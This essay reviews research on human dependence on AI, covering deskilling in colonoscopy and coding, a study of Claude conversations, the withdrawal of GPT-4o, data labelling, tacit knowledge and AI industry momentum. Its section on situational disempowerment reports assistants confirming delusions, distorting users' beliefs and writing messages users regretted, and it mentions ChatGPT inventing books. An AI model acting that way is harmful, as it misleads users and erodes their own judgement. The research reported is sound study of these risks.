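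Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI.

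A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But a before-and-after study cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. One such change in Poland was that the national screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

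In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers such hidden differences between the patients a major concern. She also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. If the software helps at all, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were doing worse even with help. The difference was also small enough to be due to chance. A comparison with clinics that did not introduce AI during those months would have shown how much of the decline had other causes.

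A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

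| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly differently than they had before using it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7% lower afterwards, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's adjusted estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different things.

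Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention when they are used to having help, then recover once it is permanently removed. That would be a change in habit rather than a loss of skill, but it would still harm patients examined on days without AI.

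The Norwegian trial also lacked a comparison group. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that does not include the Norwegian trial, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. It therefore remains unclear whether experienced doctors lose skill by using AI.

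### Learning with an assistant at hand

Beginners face a different risk, because they may never learn a skill if AI does the work that would have taught it. Shen and Tamkin tested this in their main trial by randomly dividing 52 programmers into two equal groups. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used, and was told to work as fast as possible. Only one group had an AI assistant, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

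The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into and fixed more errors during the tasks, which probably taught them this skill. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

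Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
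| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but it does not prove that asking questions raised the scores. The groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

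Larger experiments have had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a series of fraction problems. Some volunteers had an AI assistant that had been given the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

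That experiment excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems. But people who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers, so the AI group may have kept more of them. A second experiment, with 667 volunteers, tested everyone before introducing the assistant. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

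People do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group probably did worse for other reasons. The control group had just practised on eleven problems, while many in the AI group had copied the answers. People who expect help may also not try as hard when it disappears, and because pay did not depend on correct answers, the volunteers had little reason to persist. The experiments show that using AI can displace practice, but they did not measure the effects of working this way for years.

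The design of the assistant also matters. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school pupils practised maths with OpenAI's GPT-4 and became worse at doing it without help. A version that guided the pupils like a tutor did less harm. So part of the effect depends on the developer, who can make an assistant that withholds the answer for a while, although pupils in a hurry may prefer one that gives it immediately.

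### Asking an assistant what to do

A person can lose a skill without losing control of her life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They are more concerned about people who let an assistant decide what is true, what is right or what to do.

They call the harm situational disempowerment. A person suffers it to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she wants to protect a forest from developers. An assistant could mislead her into thinking it is scrubland, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that does not express her view.

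Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what a person's values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when an assistant confirms a delusion or a user asks it to make one personal decision after another. They had Anthropic's own models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe delegation of moral judgements and severe delegation of personal decisions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1% of those about software.

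In some conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. About one in 2,100 conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. About one in 5,600 contained signs that a user had done something that did not fit their values. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, commonly complaining that "it wasn't me".

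We cannot infer the share of people affected from the share of conversations affected. If severe distortion of reality occurred at random, more than half of users who have three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would experience it at least once a year. More likely, a small number of people in distress account for many of the cases. To find out, researchers would have to follow individuals, which Sharma and colleagues did not do.

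The rates are also sensitive to small errors. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a moderate case rated severe as a success. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The model probably also misses some cases, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

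In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

This could become a problem in training, since developers use people's ratings to build a preference model, which scores an assistant's answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts and found that choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

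In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may reflect changes in Claude, in the people who rated it, or in how much they were willing to confide. Sharma and colleagues also connect their findings to gradual disempowerment, a forecast that people will lose influence as AI takes over their roles in society.

The study is good evidence that some people let an assistant make personal decisions for them. It cannot show whether they would otherwise have decided for themselves, because some might have asked a friend or an astrologer. It also cannot show whether a person defers more over the months, which is what becoming dependent would mean.

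### Words that people pick up from AI

Assistants may also influence people who never ask them for advice. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast", in more than 800,000 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted. They studied speech because a rise in writing would prove little, since people may paste in AI-written text.

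The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common and eight became less common.

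The influence was uneven and partly temporary. Sports podcasts showed no increase in "delve". In science and technology, its use later fell to 15% below the predicted level, around the time a newer model became free and the word became notorious as a sign of AI writing. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. The classifier used to filter out scripted episodes was right about 90% of the time, so some probably remained in the sample.

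An experiment supports the idea that users absorb an assistant's vocabulary. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

People pick up words from each other in the same way, but one company's product can now influence millions of speakers at once. But saying "mug" harms nobody, and the decline of "delve" suggests that people can drop a borrowed word once they notice it. Evidence about vocabulary does not show that assistants change opinions in the same way.

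### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

*Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) proposes studying dependence on AI by taking it away from people who have got used to it. OpenAI did something similar, though not as an experiment, when it took GPT-4o away from its users. GPT-4o was the model behind the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite renewed protests from users.

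OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates its appeal, because people with free accounts had not been able to choose it since August. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied help explain why some people react so strongly. Users with strong attachments most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Some kept "memory files" to recreate the same companion in a new conversation. About a quarter of users who relied heavily on Claude seemed to have no working support from other people. Some worried about reaching their message limit.

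For these people, losing a model may be a serious blow. But the GPT-4o protesters were able to leave; they objected because they wanted to stay and OpenAI would not let them. They could still use GPT-5 or a rival assistant, though neither would have felt like the same companion. The protests don't show how many users suffered lasting harm and how many had adjusted a month later. A proper test would have measured users' well-being before and after the withdrawal and compared it with that of people who used other models.

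The episode is better evidence of the company's power. Ford could threaten to void a farmer's warranty, but it could not take back his car. GPT-4o ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so its users could influence the decision only by complaining or cancelling their subscriptions. That worked when OpenAI removed the model unexpectedly alongside a major launch, but it did not work six months later. People who run an openly available model on their own computers do not face this risk, which suggests that the constraint came from the owner, not the technology.

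### Which claims the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that programmers prefer to work with AI, but it does not show that they are trapped. There is also good experimental evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them, at least in the short run. The claim that experienced workers lose skills they already have rests mainly on the Polish study, and the Norwegian results count against a large, lasting loss.

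Some users hand over personal judgements, but they appear to be a small minority, and nobody has shown that ordinary users defer more over time. The claim that users cannot give up assistants has the weakest support. A few people say they cannot function without one. Researchers have paid randomly chosen Facebook users to give up the site, but they have not run a similar experiment with assistants.

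Users could become more dependent on AI as more people learn their trades with it from the start. An experienced developer who dislikes working without AI can still write code by hand, though slowly. A developer who has always had AI write her code may never have learned how, which would make her much more dependent even if her preference for using AI were no stronger. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to follow trainees for several years and regularly test them without AI, alongside others who had learned to do more of the work themselves.

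## What AI systems need from people

AI assistants also depend on people. Scholars who call AI socially embedded mean that developers make it from what people have written, that people's labour keeps it working, and that its output is useful only where people share practices that give it meaning. *Autonomous systems and their attachments* (2023), a call for papers from 4S, a society for the social study of science, proposes asking less about AI's autonomy and more about who pays for its infrastructure and how the world would have to change to accommodate it. AI's dependence on people does not necessarily give its users power over it.

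### A technology made from culture

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, should be compared with older inventions, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. Writing, print and internet search are cultural technologies, because they let people use information that others have gathered. Markets, bureaucracies and elections are social technologies, because they condense what many people know or want into something simple enough to act on. For example, a baker who sees the price of flour rise can use less of it without knowing whether a drought or a war caused the increase.

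Developers train large models on enormous collections of human writing, from which the models extract patterns that let them summarise and rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application can be seen as drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues expect such models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. This could make culture more uniform, though they think people could also design models to bring different perspectives together.

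"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" is clearly right that the models learn from what people have produced. It also claims that more data and computing power will not turn them into intelligent agents, but that does not follow. A mathematician also learns from other people's books, then proves something that is in none of them. Companies have since built large models into agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, so the contrast between an agent and a cultural technology is less sharp than it was when the paper was published in March 2025.

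Comparing AI with print or markets can also mislead if nobody specifies which feature they share. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) therefore distinguish between effects that follow from how a technology works and effects that depend on people's choices. The printing press made thousands of identical copies possible wherever people used it, but it helped split the Catholic Church only because people translated religious texts and local princes protected the reformers.

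Some critics think that language models inevitably obscure where information came from. A library catalogue points to a book with a named author, while a model blends its sources before it produces an answer. These critics think adding citations afterwards only partly solves this, though they accept that people can dispute which effects are inevitable. A reader who follows a citation can still check the claim, so the loss seems a matter of degree. But many readers will never see the original page, and they cannot correct, thank or pay an author they do not know about.

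### Labelling data

Developers also need people to label data. A labeller might listen to a recording and type what she hears, or read two answers and mark the better one. The developers then adjust the model until it gives similar labels or better answers on new material. Farrell and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people rate models' output.

For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers and subject experts from eight non-profit projects in education, health, farming and law. One project, which they call ReadAI, assesses how well children read aloud in Hindi and Marathi. Ordinary speech recognition did not suit the project because it was trained on adults and designed to smooth over the mistakes that a reading test has to record.

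The ReadAI team collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children. Besides its trained staff, 2,900 volunteers spent a total of 475 hours, or about ten minutes each, labelling 33,000 samples. The team first used noise-cancelling microphones, but the resulting model did badly in noisy schools and homes, so they had to collect data again in realistic conditions.

Another project, PROMPTS, answers text messages from mothers in several African countries. Its staff labelled about 100,000 messages by hand to train software that sends urgent ones to a human helpdesk.

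Dennison and colleagues conclude that human resources mattered more than technical expertise alone. That is plausible for these projects, but most used languages that mainstream models handle poorly, so an English-language service might need far less of this work. Two of the four researchers had helped build some of the tools, although they did not take part in the interviews. The need for labour can also shrink, as it did when PROMPTS began sending its Swahili answers straight to mothers once the model was good enough, while a helpdesk worker still reviewed the Hausa ones.

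When adapting a system to its users takes too much work, the users may have to adapt instead. Farmers in Tamil Nadu used dialect words that VetBot, a tool for questions about livestock, did not recognise. The developers began adding these words to the model's instructions, but there were too many, so they asked the farmers to use standard Tamil. This is a small case of Winner's reverse adaptation, since the farmers changed how they spoke to suit the tool.

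### Fitting a system into a workplace

An accurate system can still fail if nobody fits it into the working day. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins studied this at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. Duke had developed Sepsis Watch, which estimates how likely emergency patients are to develop sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat if they catch it early.

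Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team passed the software's warnings on to doctors. This upset the usual hierarchy, because nurses were now telling doctors which patients needed attention. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious, and asked why the software had picked out a particular patient. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a WIRED article, quotes the nurse Dina Sarro: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

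The nurses developed new routines that made the warnings easier for doctors to accept. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they also drew on what they knew of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because a new tool disrupts existing habits and lines of authority, and someone has to repair them before the tool is useful.

WIRED's article gives the nurses much of the credit for Duke's continued use of Sepsis Watch. The case shows what the nurses did, but not how much difference it made. To measure that, a hospital would have to compare wards where nurses passed on the warnings with wards where the software alerted doctors directly.

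CataractBot, a newer system in India, answers questions about cataract surgery on WhatsApp, using information the hospital has approved. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of its use at an eye hospital in Bangalore, where 318 patients and companions sent 1,992 messages. Five doctors checked the medical answers, and two patient coordinators checked answers about matters such as appointments and insurance. These experts typed a correction for any answer they marked as wrong or incomplete, and the bot used it to write a new answer. A senior surgeon decided which corrections to add to the bot's permanent store of information.

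| | Medical questions | Practical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judged the answer accurate and complete | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| The bot replied that it did not know | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| No expert checked the answer | 1.3% | 25.1% |

The corrections seem to have helped. Experts approved 65.6% of the bot's answers in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. Some of the rise could reflect easier questions, or more lenient judging, since the same experts wrote the corrections and judged the answers. But better information is most likely the main cause.

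Their work did not shrink equally for every kind of question. Many practical questions were about an individual patient, such as when her operation would start, and the bot could not see her records. Coordinators could not add these answers to the permanent store, so they would face similar questions the next day. Most of the unchecked questions arrived the day before surgery, when patients repeatedly asked about their schedule.

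In an earlier trial with 55 participants, *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) found that users trusted the bot because experts verified its answers. But in the larger deployment, the bot replied within about nine seconds, marked the answer as unverified, and waited an average of two hours and 40 minutes for an expert to check it. Dennison and colleagues say that doctors reviewed every message before patients saw it. The 2024 study describes a different procedure, though the hospital may have changed it later.

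The doctors also disagreed. One approved advice that a patient could wash her hair ten days after surgery, while another changed it to two weeks. Both versions entered the bot's store of information, and it began to reply "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days". Individual doctors kept correcting these replies. Whether an answer counted as accurate depended partly on which surgeon was responsible for the patient.

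Other projects also depended on local practice. Teachers in the Indian state of Karnataka submitted their lesson plans to supervisors as official records, so they would not use AI-written plans, however good, unless the plans followed the government's format. A judge had to approve another Indian project's translations of court judgments before release, and even approved translations had no legal standing.

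### What people learn by taking part

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued for decades that machines lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by living and working together and cannot fully write down. He began to study it in 1970, when he wrote a master's thesis about scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. He told Physics Today that "science is more about learning a language or culture" than about following formulae (*Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, 2021).

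Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain why some lasers failed. Scientists who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor, roughly the size of a car battery, on the bench. The wire to the top of the laser was then too long, and the laser failed. Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied the group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the device. This kept the wire short, so the laser could work even if they did not know why. Scientists later understood the reason and wrote it down.

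People can eventually write some tacit knowledge down, but Collins and Thorne think new research always produces more of it. They also describe how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a professionally written paper that attacked their methods. The physicists did not recognise the author or the journal, and the style reminded them of cranks who reject relativity. They had learned to make such judgements largely by talking to colleagues, and language models do not take part in those conversations.

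*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) extends the same reasoning to honesty. Children learn to speak, and to tell truth from lies, in a family, whereas a language model learns from the internet first and its developers try to correct its behaviour afterwards. Collins thought this explained why ChatGPT invented things so fluently. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his, but one apparently did not exist and two were altered versions of other people's books.

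Models have improved a great deal since then, but Collins and Thorne deny that this shows better reasoning. They point to a trick version of a well-known probability puzzle, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and later models got right. They say that in the meantime people had written more about the puzzle, or developers had corrected the models by hand.

This explanation is hard to disprove because it can attribute any failure to the model's lack of human understanding and any success to people having supplied the answer. A fair test needs a problem whose solution nobody had written down or could have given to the model. Collins and Thorne do make a testable claim of this kind, that language models have reached PhD level at searching the literature but not at original thought.

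### Evidence from 2026

An original result on the 3-SAT problem came in October 2026. The problem is to decide whether n unknowns can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where a condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination always works, but there are 2ⁿ of them, about a billion for 30 unknowns, and each further unknown doubles the number. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that even the best method would need a time that grows like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n.

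Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method whose running-time exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows. The method may still be slow on problems of practical size. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and a computer-checked version confirms the proof.

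The result shows that a language model can do original work of the highest order, which Collins and Thorne had denied. They did allow that machines might contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the rules and progress means solving set puzzles. Mathematics fits that description in one way, because a computer can check a proof regardless of its author's reputation. But they also said that such work does not require creativity, and this hypothesis had stood for about 25 years, which suggests that resolving it did. If the result counts as hypernormal science, their exception includes some of the most creative work in science, and their claim about what machines cannot do covers much less.

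People still contributed to the result, mostly before and after the discovery. Computer scientists had posed the question and decided that it was important, and the paper draws on 92 earlier works. Somebody also has to confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, about another of Anthropic's proofs, explains that the checking software cannot do this by itself. For 3-SAT, this check takes little work because researchers had already defined the question exactly.

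Understanding the proof may take longer. According to the website that hosts it, people understand "some parts". Russell Impagliazzo, one of the researchers behind the hypothesis, would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. He also worries that people may be left mainly to verify what AI discovers. His colleague Ramamohan Paturi thinks human creativity will still guide research. Whether people need to understand the proof depends on what they want to do with it. A programmer could use the algorithm without understanding it, but a teacher who didn't understand it could hardly explain it to students.

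Evidence from ordinary office work gives Collins's argument more support. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own tasks, which range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

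These weaknesses look like a lack of the judgement that researchers pick up from colleagues, but they may have other causes. A talented person on her first day at Epoch might fail too, because she would not yet know what her colleagues considered a good article. Two of the models matched an outside contractor on one task. A better test would compare models with new recruits and give both the same records of past discussions. If the models then did as well as the recruits, it would show that they had lacked information that Epoch could write down.

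The gap is also closing. In February, an Epoch researcher's attempt to automate his own work failed on every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the best models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme.

Driving is a different sort of test, because road users constantly have to work out what other people intend. In November 2026, Fortune reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Workers improvise these temporary closures to suit the site, and human drivers usually understand them even when the layout is unfamiliar. Yet Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A car can evidently drive more safely than people in most conditions and still misread an unusual situation that most people would understand.

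These results suggest that Collins identified a real difficulty but misjudged which tasks it affects. AI does best when it can check its success with a clear test, even if the problem is very hard. It does worse when success depends on what a particular group of people wants or means, though that may change as people give it more access to their work.

### Whether AI wears away what it relies on

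If AI learns from what people publish, it could reduce its own supply of training material by giving them less reason to publish. The best place to look for this effect is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. AI developers have used its pages to train language models, which can now answer many of the same questions in private.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then weak at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The quality of posts did not change, and experienced users cut back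 about as much as beginners, so the site had lost more than simple or repeated questions.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found a decline, but in their data it was concentrated among newer users. They found no decline in programming communities on Reddit, and suggested that stronger social ties had protected them. Perhaps people who go to a forum partly for company have less reason to leave when a machine can answer their questions.

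Both studies cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release. They show that an assistant can draw people away from a public source of knowledge, but not that the assistant gets worse as a result. Developers can pay experts to write new material, learn from users' conversations, or train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The 3-SAT result suggests that models can go well beyond existing writing when such checks are available.

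Other people may lose more than the AI companies do. Suppose ten programmers hit the same fault in new software. In the past, one of them might have asked about it on Stack Overflow, and the other nine could have read the reply. If all ten now ask an assistant that has no record of the fault, each may have to solve it alone. The company that runs the assistant may be able to learn from their conversations, but these are private, so an eleventh programmer who searches the web will find nothing.

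Collins has a related worry that people will adjust to language models instead of the other way round. The VetBot farmers did so knowingly and for a practical reason. Collins fears that people will gradually lower their standards of truth to match a machine's, which would be harder to notice. He offers no measurement of this.

### Why being needed does not bring control

AI companies need writers, labellers and users, but they seldom need any particular one. If one ReadAI volunteer had refused to help, the project would have lost about 11 of its 33,000 samples. All 2,900 volunteers could have caused a serious delay by refusing together, but they would have had to organise first.

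Writers have an additional problem, because they have already made much of their contribution. A power company that loses its engineers soon stops producing electricity, but a programmer who stops posting on Stack Overflow withholds only future answers, because existing models keep what they learned from the old ones. Farrell and colleagues think that AI therefore tends to weaken the people who provide its data and the people on whom others use it, while it strengthens experts and policymakers. They add that writers and publishers have always needed each other while wanting to pay each other as little as possible. When a few companies own the models, they are well placed to keep most of the gain.

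Some people have control over an AI system, usually because an institution has given it to them. CataractBot's doctors could reject an answer with one tap, and the hospital had set up the bot so that their corrections changed its later answers. Britain's subpostmasters had no similar way to correct Horizon, although the Post Office needed them to run its branches. The difference came from what the hospital and the Post Office chose to build and whom they were willing to believe.

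Someone other than the user often has this kind of control. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the government opposes chemical farming, so FarmerChat, a tool that advises farmers, uses only the government's own documents there. A farmer who wants to know about pesticides has to ask elsewhere. California, rather than Waymo's passengers, decided whether the company's cars could use freeways, because a company needs the state's permission to run driverless cars.

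Users might gain more control through new rules and organisations. Farrell and colleagues recall that print acquired editors, peer review and libel laws, and banks acquired deposit insurance, only after long campaigns. Writers could bargain together over future work, and a hospital could give patients a quick way to dispute an AI system's answer.

Without such arrangements, people can still neglect the work a system needs from them, but this may hurt its users more than its owners. CataractBot's coordinators left a quarter of the practical questions unchecked, many of them from patients asking when to arrive for surgery the next day.

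## Whether the AI industry has gained momentum of its own

A hospital that runs an AI system has more control over it than the patients do, but even the companies that build such systems may not be entirely free to change course. They have signed contracts, hired people and made promises to investors on the assumption that AI will keep growing. Similar commitments gave momentum to the electric power systems that Hughes studied. Researchers can look for momentum in AI before the outcome is known, whereas historians who test Hughes's theory on streetcars or coal already know what happened.

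### Money promised and money spent

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's figures for the first four companies' capital spending in 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The spending boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

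Committed spending differs from the sunk capital that kept old power stations running, because a company that has only promised to spend money may still be able to keep it, depending on the contract. It can postpone a building it has not started, but it must pay the rent on a 30-year lease or find another tenant. The $3 trillion total does not show how much of the money is committed as firmly as that lease.

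Computer chips also age much faster than power stations. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting every chip sold to date. On that estimate, chips sold before mid-2025 supplied only about 22% of the capacity a year later. A utility could keep using its old turbines for decades, but an AI company that stopped buying chips would soon fall behind. In Hughes's comparison with physics, the industry has more velocity than mass. It depends less on what companies have already bought than on investors' willingness to keep paying.

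*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes this dependence as a loop. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and capable AI may make workers and organisations more productive. Expected productivity gains then attract more finance. The loop is vulnerable because finance can run ahead of productivity, since a company can order a data centre long before its customers learn to use it profitably. Herrera's account is conceptual and does not estimate the size of this gap. If the gap proves large, the owners of half-empty data centres will have the same reason to stimulate demand that power companies had when they advertised appliances.

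### Who else depends on the industry

The power industry gained momentum from engineers whose skills were worth most inside it. AI has created a lot of work, but much of it is less specialised. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs estimated construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend. An electrician who wires a data centre can also wire a hospital. The leading AI companies also use their own models to write most of their code, so they may never need as many specialists per dollar invested as the utilities did.

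People can also become dependent on AI if they decide not to learn skills they expect it to take over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to translate documents well in ten years, fewer of them will study translation, and firms will have less reason to train translators. The resulting shortage makes AI more necessary, even if it translates less well than expected.

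Suppliers have a simpler interest in growth. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier. Xinhua reported that about 93% of it came from data centres. Nvidia therefore has as much to lose from a slowdown as General Electric had when utilities stopped ordering bigger turbines.

For customers, Herrera suggests a test drawn from studies of infrastructure. A technology has become infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. At some software companies, AI is close to meeting the first condition. Engineer's Codex reported in November 2026 that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the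 work with AI and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

If few people at a company have read most of a program's code, they may need AI to repair it, even though the finished program runs without AI. They may be able to use a different AI from the one they used before, since several companies sell models of similar ability. A customer can therefore depend heavily on AI and still be free to switch suppliers, which gives momentum to the industry but not to each firm in it.

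Governments depend on AI in war as well as in administration. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. Commanders who have planned at that speed would be reluctant to slow down while a rival might be as fast. An interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations discusses what the writer Sebastian Mallaby calls the "AI trilemma". American officials want an advantage over China and faster growth, but they also have to prevent a security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public. Strict rules would help with the last two aims and might damage the first.

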